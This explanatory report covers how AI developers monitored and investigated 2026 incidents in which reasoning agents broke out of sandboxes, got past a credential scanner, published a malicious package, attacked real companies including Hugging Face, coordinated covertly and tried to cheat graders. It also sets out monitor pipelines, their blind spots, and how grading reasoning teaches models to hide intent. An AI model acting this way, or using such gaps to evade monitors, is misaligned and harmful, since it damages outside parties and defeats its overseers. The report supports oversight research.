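# Monitoring, diagnosis and prompt changes after misaligned behaviour in deployed reasoning models

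## Background: how reasoning models are deployed and what went wrong

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI sell access to these models, use them for their own programming and research, and test them before release, often with outside partners. Occasionally a model does something its developer did not want. Retraining it takes weeks or longer, so the developer usually starts by searching the records of what the model did, looking for the cause, rewriting its instructions, and adding software that monitors the model or can stop it.

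A company can use a model in a public product, internally, or in an evaluation, a test that the company or a partner runs to find out what the model can do. The best-documented failures of 2026 happened in internal use and in evaluations. For the evaluations, the companies had deliberately switched off safeguards that protect their public products.

### An agent at work

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a calendar program whose tests fail every 29 February. Before her request, the model receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, such as "work only in the project folder" and "ask before you delete anything". The model writes a few lines of reasoning, concluding that the fault is probably in the function that adds a year to a date. It then issues a tool call, which is structured text requesting an action from the surrounding software, in this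 case running the tests. That software, called the harness, runs the command and adds the output to the text the model reads. The model then reasons again and makes its next call.

A model that works through a task in this loop over many turns is an agent. Its trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning, actions and results, and the transcript is the written record of that sequence. In this example, the tests pass after sixty turns and the agent reports back. That is short by current standards, and the most important trajectories discussed below ran to between 1,300 and 2,100 actions.

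The commands run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that might hold a copy of the project and a store of approved software packages, with no internet access. If the sandbox is secure, the agent cannot get out of it whatever it writes, whereas a rule in the system prompt only makes some actions less likely. The agent's only information about the sandbox comes from the developer's description and the output of its own commands, and these can conflict.

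Such sessions can be studied only because the chain of thought often contains a stated reason for each step. But it is still text that the model produced, and models do not always write down everything that affects what they do. It is therefore safer to say "the model wrote that the site was simulated" than "the model believed that the site was simulated".

### Misaligned behaviour, misuse and error

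Three things could go wrong with the calendar program. The agent might misunderstand leap years and leave the fault in place, which is an ordinary error. The programmer might ask for a hidden function that steals her colleagues' passwords, and the agent might write it. This is misuse, because the harmful purpose comes from a person. Or the agent might delete the failing test and report success, even though it had the skill to do better and nobody asked it to cheat. This is misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by the model that goes against what its developer or user intended.

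Deleting the test is also a small example of reward hacking, which means earning the training reward without doing the task as intended. During training, a program typically checks the result and scores it. If the program checks only whether all remaining tests pass, a model that deletes the test gets the full score, and training makes it more likely to do so again.

Error and misalignment are harder to tell apart when an agent misunderstands its situation. An agent that attacks a real company because it believes the company is part of an exercise has made a factual mistake. Whether it is also misaligned depends on how much evidence it had that the company was real, and on how it treated that evidence.

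### Where a developer can step in

The developer could have changed the outcome of that session in five places. Training shaped the model's habits before the session. The system prompt contained its instructions, including what to leave alone. A monitor, usually another model, can review the agent's actions. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, while a blocking monitor can refuse an action, pause the session or end it while the agent is working. The sandbox determines what the agent's commands can reach. Access, the bluntest of the five controls, determines who, if anyone, may run the model and on which tasks.

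Access and network rules can change within hours. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, its staff blocked the evaluation involved that day, and at first denied all outbound network access to the research sandboxes. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the same day it began to review its transcripts, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

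A system prompt is text, so a new version can take effect with the next session, although finding wording that works may take much longer. Monitors take longer to change than prompts, and training takes the longest. Anthropic built and deployed a new blocking monitor for its evaluations in the month or so after the July incidents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In April 2026, before any of this came to light, Anthropic had frozen changes to its training environments (the practice tasks, with their automatic scoring) for roughly a month to check and repair them. A model still has to train on the repaired tasks before its behaviour can improve.

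Being able to change a control quickly doesn't help if the control is missing where the failure happens. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without the system prompts OpenAI uses in its products, so changing those prompts would not have affected the agents.

### Recall and precision

Two numbers describe how well a monitor works. Recall is the share of bad cases that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are truly bad cases:

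$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{bad cases flagged}}{\text{all bad cases}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{bad cases flagged}}{\text{all cases flagged}}.$$

If a monitor flags 50 of 10,000 sessions, and those 50 include 15 of the 20 bad ones, its recall is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/50, or 30%. Setting the monitor to flag more sessions will usually raise recall and lower precision.

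High precision is hard to achieve when bad sessions are rare. If one session in 10,000 is bad and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, it raises about 100 false alarms for each true one, so its precision is about 1% even if it catches every bad session. Reviewers have to spend time on these false alarms if the monitor runs offline, and a monitor that blocks sessions would stop about 100 harmless ones for each bad one.

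Precision is also easier to measure than recall. Reviewers can estimate precision by reading the flagged sessions and counting how many are actually bad. To estimate recall, they would also need to know about the bad sessions that the monitor missed, and nobody has a list of those. Past incidents are therefore valuable test material, because reviewers already know the right answer.

### OpenAI's long-running model

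The first set of cases comes from inside OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) concerns a general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, the company had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI then deployed the model internally for limited, monitored use.

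One task there was an internal evaluation based on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions, which ask entrants to submit publicly on GitHub. The sandbox should have prevented this, but the model spent about an hour finding a weakness in it, got out, and opened a public submission. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

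OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already read it, and several later record entries cite it. One was by Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that the company Prime Intellect was running on the same contest. The faster training recipe hurt nobody, but the case shows that developers can undo little by responding after something is public.

In another task, the model noticed that other systems had submitted successful but private solutions, and it tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. A scanner that looks for access credentials blocked the first attempt, and the model then got round it. The model was open about this in its chain of thought and its comments to the user.

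OpenAI paused access to the model and later restored it for a limited group, after further training and with a new monitor in place. The company gives no count of sessions or incidents, so the two stories show that the model would do such things, but not how often.

### Four capture-the-flag exercises at Anthropic

Anthropic's incidents all took place in evaluations. In a capture-the-flag task, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag, from a target machine, usually by breaking in. Anthropic runs these security exercises before release to learn how dangerous a model's hacking skills might be. It turns off the cyber safeguards that ship with its public models, mainly classifiers that block prohibited hacking work, because they would hide what the model can do. The models still had their ordinary safety training.

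One partner company, Irregular, had built all the environments. Anthropic had told the models in all four prompts that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. No one had specified in the prompts which systems were in scope, so an agent that ran out of ideas on its assigned target had no written limit on where to look next.

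The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was given the task of hacking a fictional company. In the exercise material, it found a mention of a Python package that an employee would install regularly but that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model decided to publish a malicious package under that name and wait. It used most of the session's 1,881 actions to get an account, trying many email providers, searching for a phone number, and briefly looking for money to pay for one. At one point it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay. It then persuaded itself, with fair confidence, that the internet around it was simulated, and continued.

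PyPI removed the malicious package less than an hour after it was uploaded, but by then 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that scan new packages for malware. One scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that vendor's live database. The model was preparing a second malicious package when the session timed out.

In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a user's name in a fictional company's chat application. It attacked the intended target unsuccessfully for about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model noted in its reasoning that the site was real but treated it as part of the exercise anyway. It downloaded user records, read private data and deleted a user account. This happened in four runs of the exercise, all against the same company, so it is unlikely to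 have been a fluke.

The third model was an unreleased internal research model from Anthropic. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working. The agent searched for the missing machine, reached the public internet, and ran checks to find out whether it was real. It concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, so it assumed that the machines at neighbouring network addresses were other contestants' targets. It tried to enter several of them and got into one. Late in the run, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope, and stopped.

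An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January 2026. After accidentally making its own target unreachable, the agent saw that the task was impossible and rightly tried to end the session with the command provided, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it explored, found a machine belonging to an outside party, gained administrator access with a password it had found, and read one person's private information. It stopped when its token budget ran out.

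Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. It found the fourth in August, while assembling material for outside investigators, in a batch of transcripts that the review had failed to collect. In July, nobody could have known that the review had found only three of the four incidents.

Anthropic also changed its interpretation of these events. Its July report called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had, perhaps reasonably, mistaken real systems for simulated ones. After a longer investigation of the causes, it withdrew that view in September. It now describes two kinds of misalignment: recklessness and what it calls biased reasoning, which means reading evidence selectively to justify carrying on. It also concedes that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they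 believed. The later interpretation seems better supported, at least for Mythos 5, given how far the model had to go out of its way to publish the package. Even so, Anthropic was responsible for the false statement about internet access, which gave every one of these agents a reason to dismiss evidence that the systems were real.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Each of Anthropic's runs involved a single agent, whereas hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in the Hugging Face incident. That incident also happened during an evaluation, on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a program and retrieve a flag. Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended.

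On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, many with budgets that let them run for days. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they shared one internal service for fetching software packages, and some agents found that they could leave messages for one another there.

The best account of what came next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents used the improvised message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran a highly persistent internal research model that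 OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its cyber classifiers.

The agents had reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package store. Between 11 and 13 July, they used leaked credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran their own code on 41 dataset-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

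OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to reward hacking, saying that agents with impossible puzzles were looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a somewhat different account. They say the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct flag for any task, but expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. On this account, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI was running no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags on the first night and received full marks.

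Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to cheat, but the independent one supports its explanation of their motive with more published detail. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They estimate that the agents in this set produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts, many of which have gaps, record a bit over 90% of it. They could not read that much text themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to do most of the reading. They acknowledge that they caught it making a number of errors and might not have noticed if it had misled them. The account's broad outline is probably reliable, but its exact counts and individual anecdotes deserve a little more caution.

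Detection was slow. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI received an alert about odd activity in its research systems on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. Its post about the long-running model is also dated 20 July.

There had been earlier signs. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board during training, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package store as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and resumed its cyber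 evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this history as a series of missed warnings, while OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The June alarm was a true positive, and the run continued even though the staff who investigated it understood what the agents were doing.

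## Monitors that read transcripts after the fact

By March 2026, OpenAI had been using a language model for five months to read transcripts of the coding agents its own staff use to write and run software. This monitor works offline, so it cannot prevent anything in the session it is reading, but it can flag a bad session to a person in time to change the instructions, access or sandbox for the next one.

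### OpenAI's monitor for coding agents

The blogger miclchen, in *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk*, describes a monitor that sees the whole conversation: the chain of thought, user and developer messages, and every tool call and its output. The judge is GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI reasoning model, set to its maximum reasoning effort. The monitor needs the whole conversation because many actions are ambiguous on their own. For example, copying a file of passwords is alarming unless the user asked for a backup.

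The monitor sorts what it flags by type of behaviour and severity, and the flagged sessions go to two groups of human reviewers, the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. According to miclchen's summary, the monitor reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI staff have made a stronger claim, that the more severe cases go to human review within 30 minutes.

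Less than 0.1% of internal coding traffic goes unmonitored, mostly sessions that employees run on custom or local set-ups. This figure covers only coding traffic, so it doesn't show whether evaluations are monitored, such as the one from which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face four months later.

In those first five months the monitor reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, IT Brief Australia reported. About 1,000 conversations, fewer than one in 10,000, triggered moderate-severity alerts. Many of these came from red-teaming, in which staff provoke bad behaviour to test whether the monitor detects it, so the number of real cases is lower. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, where a model knowingly pursues its own aims and hides them.

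Most of the real cases that OpenAI has described involve agents too intent on finishing their task. Some tried to get around restrictions, and some tried to upload files to the public internet. In one exception, an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with instructions for the asker to delete files. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. The agent could equally have been trying to stop the loop, and the monitor's flag isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

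OpenAI uses its latest model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to monitor copies of the same model, so if the model were scheming, the monitor might decline to report it. OpenAI staff accept that they have to watch for this. They argue that the strongest model is still the best monitor, and they also run other monitors, including older models, over the same sessions. The misbehaviour they see supports their case, because an agent that breaks a rule to finish its own task has no obvious reason to cover for another agent doing the same. This reasoning would fail for a model with lasting goals that its copies shared. An older monitor offers some protection there, though perhaps not much if the newer model can write things the older one doesn't understand.

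### Why matching employee reports is not recall

OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that nobody had. This is a useful check, since a monitor that failed it would be in trouble. But it measures the following:

$$\frac{\text{bad cases that employees reported and the monitor flagged}}{\text{bad cases that employees reported}}$$

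This equals recall only if the cases employees report are a fair sample of all bad cases, which they almost certainly aren't. People report what they notice, and what a person notices in passing is usually easy for a monitor to detect too.

Suppose there were 100 bad sessions. In 20 of them, the agent did something obvious, such as deleting the user's working folder, and the user reported it. In the other 80, it did something harder to notice, such as loosening a test in the middle of a very long change, and nobody reported it. The monitor flags all 20 reported sessions and 16 of the unreported ones. It therefore catches 100% of the sessions that employees reported, but its recall across all the bad sessions is 36%.

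The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported only ten cases, and these were a fair sample, a monitor with a recall of 75% would still flag all ten about one time in 18.

Red-teaming lets developers count the bad sessions a monitor misses, because they know how many they planted. Both OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors this way. The resulting recall figure is for planted attacks, and it applies to real misbehaviour only to the extent that the planted sessions resemble it. A close resemblance is hard to achieve because staff can plant only the kinds of misbehaviour they have thought of.

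### Why developers use two stages

When bad transcripts are rare, even a very good monitor can flag more transcripts than its reviewers can read. If 100 of 10 million transcripts are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. A team that can read 50 transcripts a week would need almost four years to review them all.

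So the developer adds a second stage, which reads only what the first one flagged. Say it keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones:

| | Bad sessions | Harmless sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 | |
| After the first stage | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second stage | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The same team now finishes in under four weeks, and nearly half the transcripts it opens are real cases. The second stage reads only about a thousandth of the traffic, so a slow and expensive method is practical there.

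Using several stages lowers recall, because later stages can't recover a session that an earlier one has dropped. If each of two stages catches 90% of the bad sessions that reach it, the pipeline catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of all bad sessions.

The 1% figure also depends on the second stage being able to tell the first stage's correct flags from its false ones. If the second stage used the same model, question and text, it would tend to repeat the first stage's mistakes and keep most of the false flags. It needs something the first stage lacked, such as more of the conversation, a list of known false alarms, or a better model.

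### Anthropic's pipeline

Anthropic monitors its staff's use of Claude this way, and described the system in a Risk Report in August 2026. The report covers the period up to 15 July, just before the company began the review that uncovered its cyber incidents, so it shows the monitoring in place when those incidents went unnoticed.

There are two first-stage monitors. Claude Opus 4.6 reads completions only, meaning the text that the agent itself produced. This saves a great deal of reading, because an agent's prompt contains the session so far and grows with every turn. Claude Opus 4.8 reads prompts as well as completions, which costs more and tells it what the agent was responding to. Neither reads everything. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog rud.is, sets out the shares for internal traffic:

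| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with reasoning, from the most common agent harnesses | Opus 4.6, completions only | all |
| Other completions with reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6, completions only | 5% |
| Tool calls with possible impact, from common coding harnesses | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 0.2% |
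| Everything else | Opus 4.8, prompts and completions | 0.02%, not consistently |

Anything the completions-only monitor flags also goes to Opus 4.8. About half of the text passing through the agent harnesses reaches the fuller monitor at some point. This is more than you would expect from the 25% in the table, presumably because each request repeats the earlier part of its session.

The monitors look for agents that deceive their users, seriously violate their users' wishes, sabotage a task, weaken security, or make themselves or other agents harder to observe. They also look for anything that contributes to eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic has listed, such as an agent copying itself outside the company or poisoning the training data of later models.

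A second stage then removes the common kinds of false alarm and condenses the rest by hierarchical summarisation. One pass turns each exchange into a short structured summary, and the next summarises those summaries. This method suits cases in which no single step looks bad but the series does. Anthropic had earlier used it to look for people abusing Claude's ability to operate a computer. Finally, researchers in AI control, which studies how to keep AI systems safe even if they are misaligned, read about 50 trajectories a week and escalate the worrying ones.

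According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the second stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discards most of the true positives. In the earlier example, that reduction would leave about 54 of the 10,000 false flags. If the stage kept 40% of the 90 true flags, 36 would remain. Precision would then be 40%, but the pipeline would miss nearly two in three bad sessions.

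How much this matters depends on which sessions get lost. If the losses are random, repeated misbehaviour will eventually surface. With a 36% chance of surfacing each time, something an agent does ten times has about a 99% chance of reaching a reviewer at least once. A single disastrous session still has a 64% chance of being missed. If the filter always discards one kind of misbehaviour, misclassifying it as a familiar false alarm, repetition doesn't help. thezvi is right to worry most about this last possibility.

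Anthropic let a member of METR's staff attack the pipeline for three weeks in February and March. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, and none as severe as those the company already knew about. The worst weaknesses were therefore ones Anthropic knew of and had not yet closed. Anthropic concedes that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and that a sufficiently aware model could predict some of the gaps. When it asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses, none named these. This is mildly reassuring at best, since a model that meant to use a weakness would have good reason to leave it out.

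The monitors deliberately skip any step without a tool call, on the theory that an agent cannot do damage by writing text. thezvi objects that an agent can plan or try to persuade its user in such a step, and that no part of the traffic should be known to be unwatched. Reading a small random sample of those steps would take little extra work, and no step would then be certain to go unwatched.

### Sessions that no monitor read

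An offline monitor can flag a session only if someone has recorded it and passed it on. Several of Anthropic's failures happened before the session reached the monitor.

In one of them, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic wasn't logging this employee's use of AI, and the offline monitors didn't cover it. Following old instructions that nobody had revisited, the agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and these ran unmonitored too. One of these further agents deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster, which staff discovered because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks it meant to delete only its own jobs, which would make this an error and not misalignment, but there is no monitoring record to confirm this.

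According to rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating took place in the traffic that it sampled at 0.2%. The monitors probably had a better than one in 500 chance of seeing them, because the sampling rate seems to apply to single requests and these sessions were very long. If each of the 1,881 actions in the Mythos 5 session was one request, a 0.2% sample would have included about four of them on average, and would have missed the session completely only about 2% of the time. It would have had about a 28% chance of including at least one of the 166 or so actions in which the model published its malicious package and used the credentials it collected. A request from later in the session might also have contained a record of those actions.

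The low sampling rate may be only part of the explanation. The judge still had to flag a sampled request, which then had to pass the filter, and the judge can make mistakes. When Anthropic later ran its newer offline monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the agent's own reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

When a partner runs the test, the developer may not have the transcripts. In late July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. The models had their usual safeguards off and were deliberately given internet access. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When Anthropic published its Risk Report in mid-August, it had not yet reviewed those transcripts and could say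 little about Mythos 5's conduct beyond what the institute had told it.

On 31 August Anthropic said it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections, which would address the case of the deleted jobs more directly than reading transcripts would.

In public products, how long the company keeps its records often limits what a monitor can review. Some of Anthropic's business customers have agreements under which it stores nothing, but it now intends to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. It mainly wants to catch misuse by people, since someone planning an attack may spread the work over many requests that each look innocent. An agent's misbehaviour can be spread out in the same way, and a monitor that sees one request at a time will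 miss both. Customers who chose Anthropic because it kept no records may not accept the change, and some regulated companies could leave over it.

### Searching for past incidents

Anthropic's monitors did not find any of its four cyber incidents. The company began its July review two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The earliest incident Anthropic then knew of dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to the company that nothing in its answers suggested its systems would ever have caught these cases. The fourth incident went undetected for about seven months.

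That review covered the roughly 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet during a cyber evaluation. Reading every transcript closely would have taken time, and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly, so it relied on an agentic search, in which Claude searched the collection and followed up leads. This method is fast, but the agent chooses where to look, so there is no guarantee that every transcript was read.

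This search missed the fourth incident because the company had failed to collect the batch containing it, so a more careful reader would not have helped. The recall of a search depends as much on the collection as on the judge, and a figure such as "three incidents in 141,000 transcripts" does not show how complete the collection was.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. These included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests its models for dangerous abilities, along with subagent logs and transcripts from training environments and many evaluations unrelated to security. Having Claude read them all would have been very expensive, so the company again used two stages. The first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%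 of the total. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The search found all four known cases, which is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four one time in 16, and the people who designed this one already knew what the four looked like. The first stage gives a better reason for confidence. An agent can hardly attack a machine on the public internet without an address appearing somewhere in its transcript, so that stage should miss very little. The second stage depends on Claude's judgement of 9.2 million transcripts, too many for any team of people to check. The search also does not rule out milder incidents, or misbehaviour that stayed within Anthropic's own network.

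Another search from the same period looked for misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, a wrong setting let traffic from outside workers who rate Claude's answers run without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. The error affected about 50,000 people and about 133 million exchanges, and it also switched off the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to review the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate red-teaming, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no worrying misuse in them. Keeping transcripts lets a developer run checks that it failed to run at the time, although the results may come too late to help anyone.

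### Why developers leave the chain of thought untrained

All of these monitors rely on what the agent writes in its reasoning. Deleting a failing test looks much like ordinary tidying, but if the chain of thought reads "this test fails, so I will remove it and the rest will pass", there is little doubt about why the agent did it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

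Monitorability is the degree to which a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading that reasoning, and it is possible to put a number on it. In April 2026 Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released many of OpenAI's tests for it, together with code for a score called g-mean². This is the square of the geometric mean of recall and a second share, which is simply their product:

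$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times \frac{\text{harmless cases left alone}}{\text{all harmless cases}}.$$

The score is the share of bad cases a monitor flags (its recall) multiplied by the share of harmless cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags everything or nothing therefore scores 0, while one that catches 90% of the bad cases and leaves 80% of the harmless ones alone scores 0.72. In some of the tests, the researchers change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a hint to the answer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint made a difference.

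The method works only while a model has no incentive to make its reasoning look good. If a grader penalises bad intentions in the chain of thought during training, a model can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad behaviour or by no longer writing about it. The grader cannot tell these apart, so training rewards both. When OpenAI penalised models for bad thoughts in a 2025 experiment, the models learned to hide their intent and kept misbehaving. OpenAI has since had a policy against directly grading chains of thought when it trains reasoning models.

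OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that they had accidentally let graders see models' reasoning during training. OpenAI used a new automated check to find that this had happened in some of the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis. OpenAI chose GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models, to read its agents' transcripts.

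Anthropic has a longer record of such errors. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* traces the problem back to Claude Opus 4 and argues that the company should have reworked its process after an early error with Opus 4.6. Instead, a further error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The August Risk Report, as thezvi quotes it, gives newer estimates, measured as the share of training episodes in which reasoning leaked: 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and under 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after thinking it had closed almost all of them.

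These percentages are a poor guide to how much harm was done. A grader that looks for bad intentions in the reasoning puts a lot of pressure on what the model writes, even in a small share of episodes, while one that can see the reasoning but scores only whether the program works puts on little. Anthropic thinks the leaks substantially damaged monitorability in one model, Mythos Preview, based on results from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to carry out a secret side task while a monitor watches. Anthropic saw no sign that the model's reasoning had become less faithful in general.

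Keeping the reasoning away from the graders does not remove the pressure entirely. Developers will want to train away any bad behaviour they find with a monitor, and a developer that then keeps the version that sets off the fewest alarms is selecting partly for models whose reasoning the monitor can't read. thezvi would therefore like monitors to serve only as an alarm of last resort. That seems too strict, since a developer that never acts on what its monitor finds has little use for one. But repairing the faulty task that taught a model to cheat puts much less pressure on its reasoning than punishing it for writing about cheating. Anthropic took some account of this pressure in August, when it added a classifier to its riskier training environments and changed the design to avoid rewarding models for evading it.

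In its work on whether models can control their chains of thought, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor, but warned that this may not last.

People outside the companies already see less of the transcript. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, because rivals could use the full text to train copies. Since Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases much of what the agent writes between tool calls. A business that wants to monitor its own Claude agents therefore has to work from their actions and a paraphrase.

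## Finding out why the model did it

After a monitor or a complaint reveals misaligned behaviour, the developer needs to know the cause to choose the right fix. If an agent attacked a real company because its instructions were misleading, better instructions may be enough. If it would have attacked under clear instructions too, the developer has to change the training.

Two investigations from 2026 show how much the difficulty of finding a cause can vary. OpenAI traced a harmless verbal habit to one reward used in training. Anthropic investigated why Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the real internet during an evaluation. It learned a lot about how the model had reasoned, but found no single cause.

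### Goblins in ChatGPT

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's public models developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company looked for the cause. It first checked in November 2025, after users complained that the new model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI counted several verbal tics, including "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had seen the word a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can rise by a large percentage and still be rare, and OpenAI was not especially alarmed. The timing suggested that the new model was responsible, but not which of its many differences from the old model had caused the habit.

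With GPT-5.4 the creatures became more common still, and this time OpenAI looked at which conversations they appeared in. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which came with its own system prompt. The prompt for "Nerdy" asked for an enthusiastic mentor who used playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The number of mentions per response was therefore far higher with Nerdy than without it:

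$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78 \text{ times as high}.$$

A prompt that asks for playfulness would explain some of that, but not the third of the mentions that came from conversations without the Nerdy prompt, or the growth from one model to the next. So OpenAI examined reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model writes many answers to the same task and a reward signal scores each one. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out, favouring the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

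Comparing answers to the same task is a good design because it rules out the possibility that some tasks both prompt mentions of goblins and happen to earn high scores. It does not rule out that the answers with goblins were also more playful in other ways and scored well for that. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same answers again. The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it measures how consistent the preference was and gives little information about its size. These limits don't matter much for the repair, because answers with goblins tended to earn more reward and training would have made them more common whatever the reason.

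OpenAI still had to explain the goblins in conversations without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied. It tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 2 in 100 answers to 4 in 100 with the prompt, they also roughly doubled without it, perhaps from 2 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000. The same network produces both kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

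The habit could also reinforce itself. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate them. If those answers mention goblins, the next round of training teaches the model to mention goblins more. OpenAI found many such examples in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The data also mentioned frogs, but mostly for legitimate reasons.

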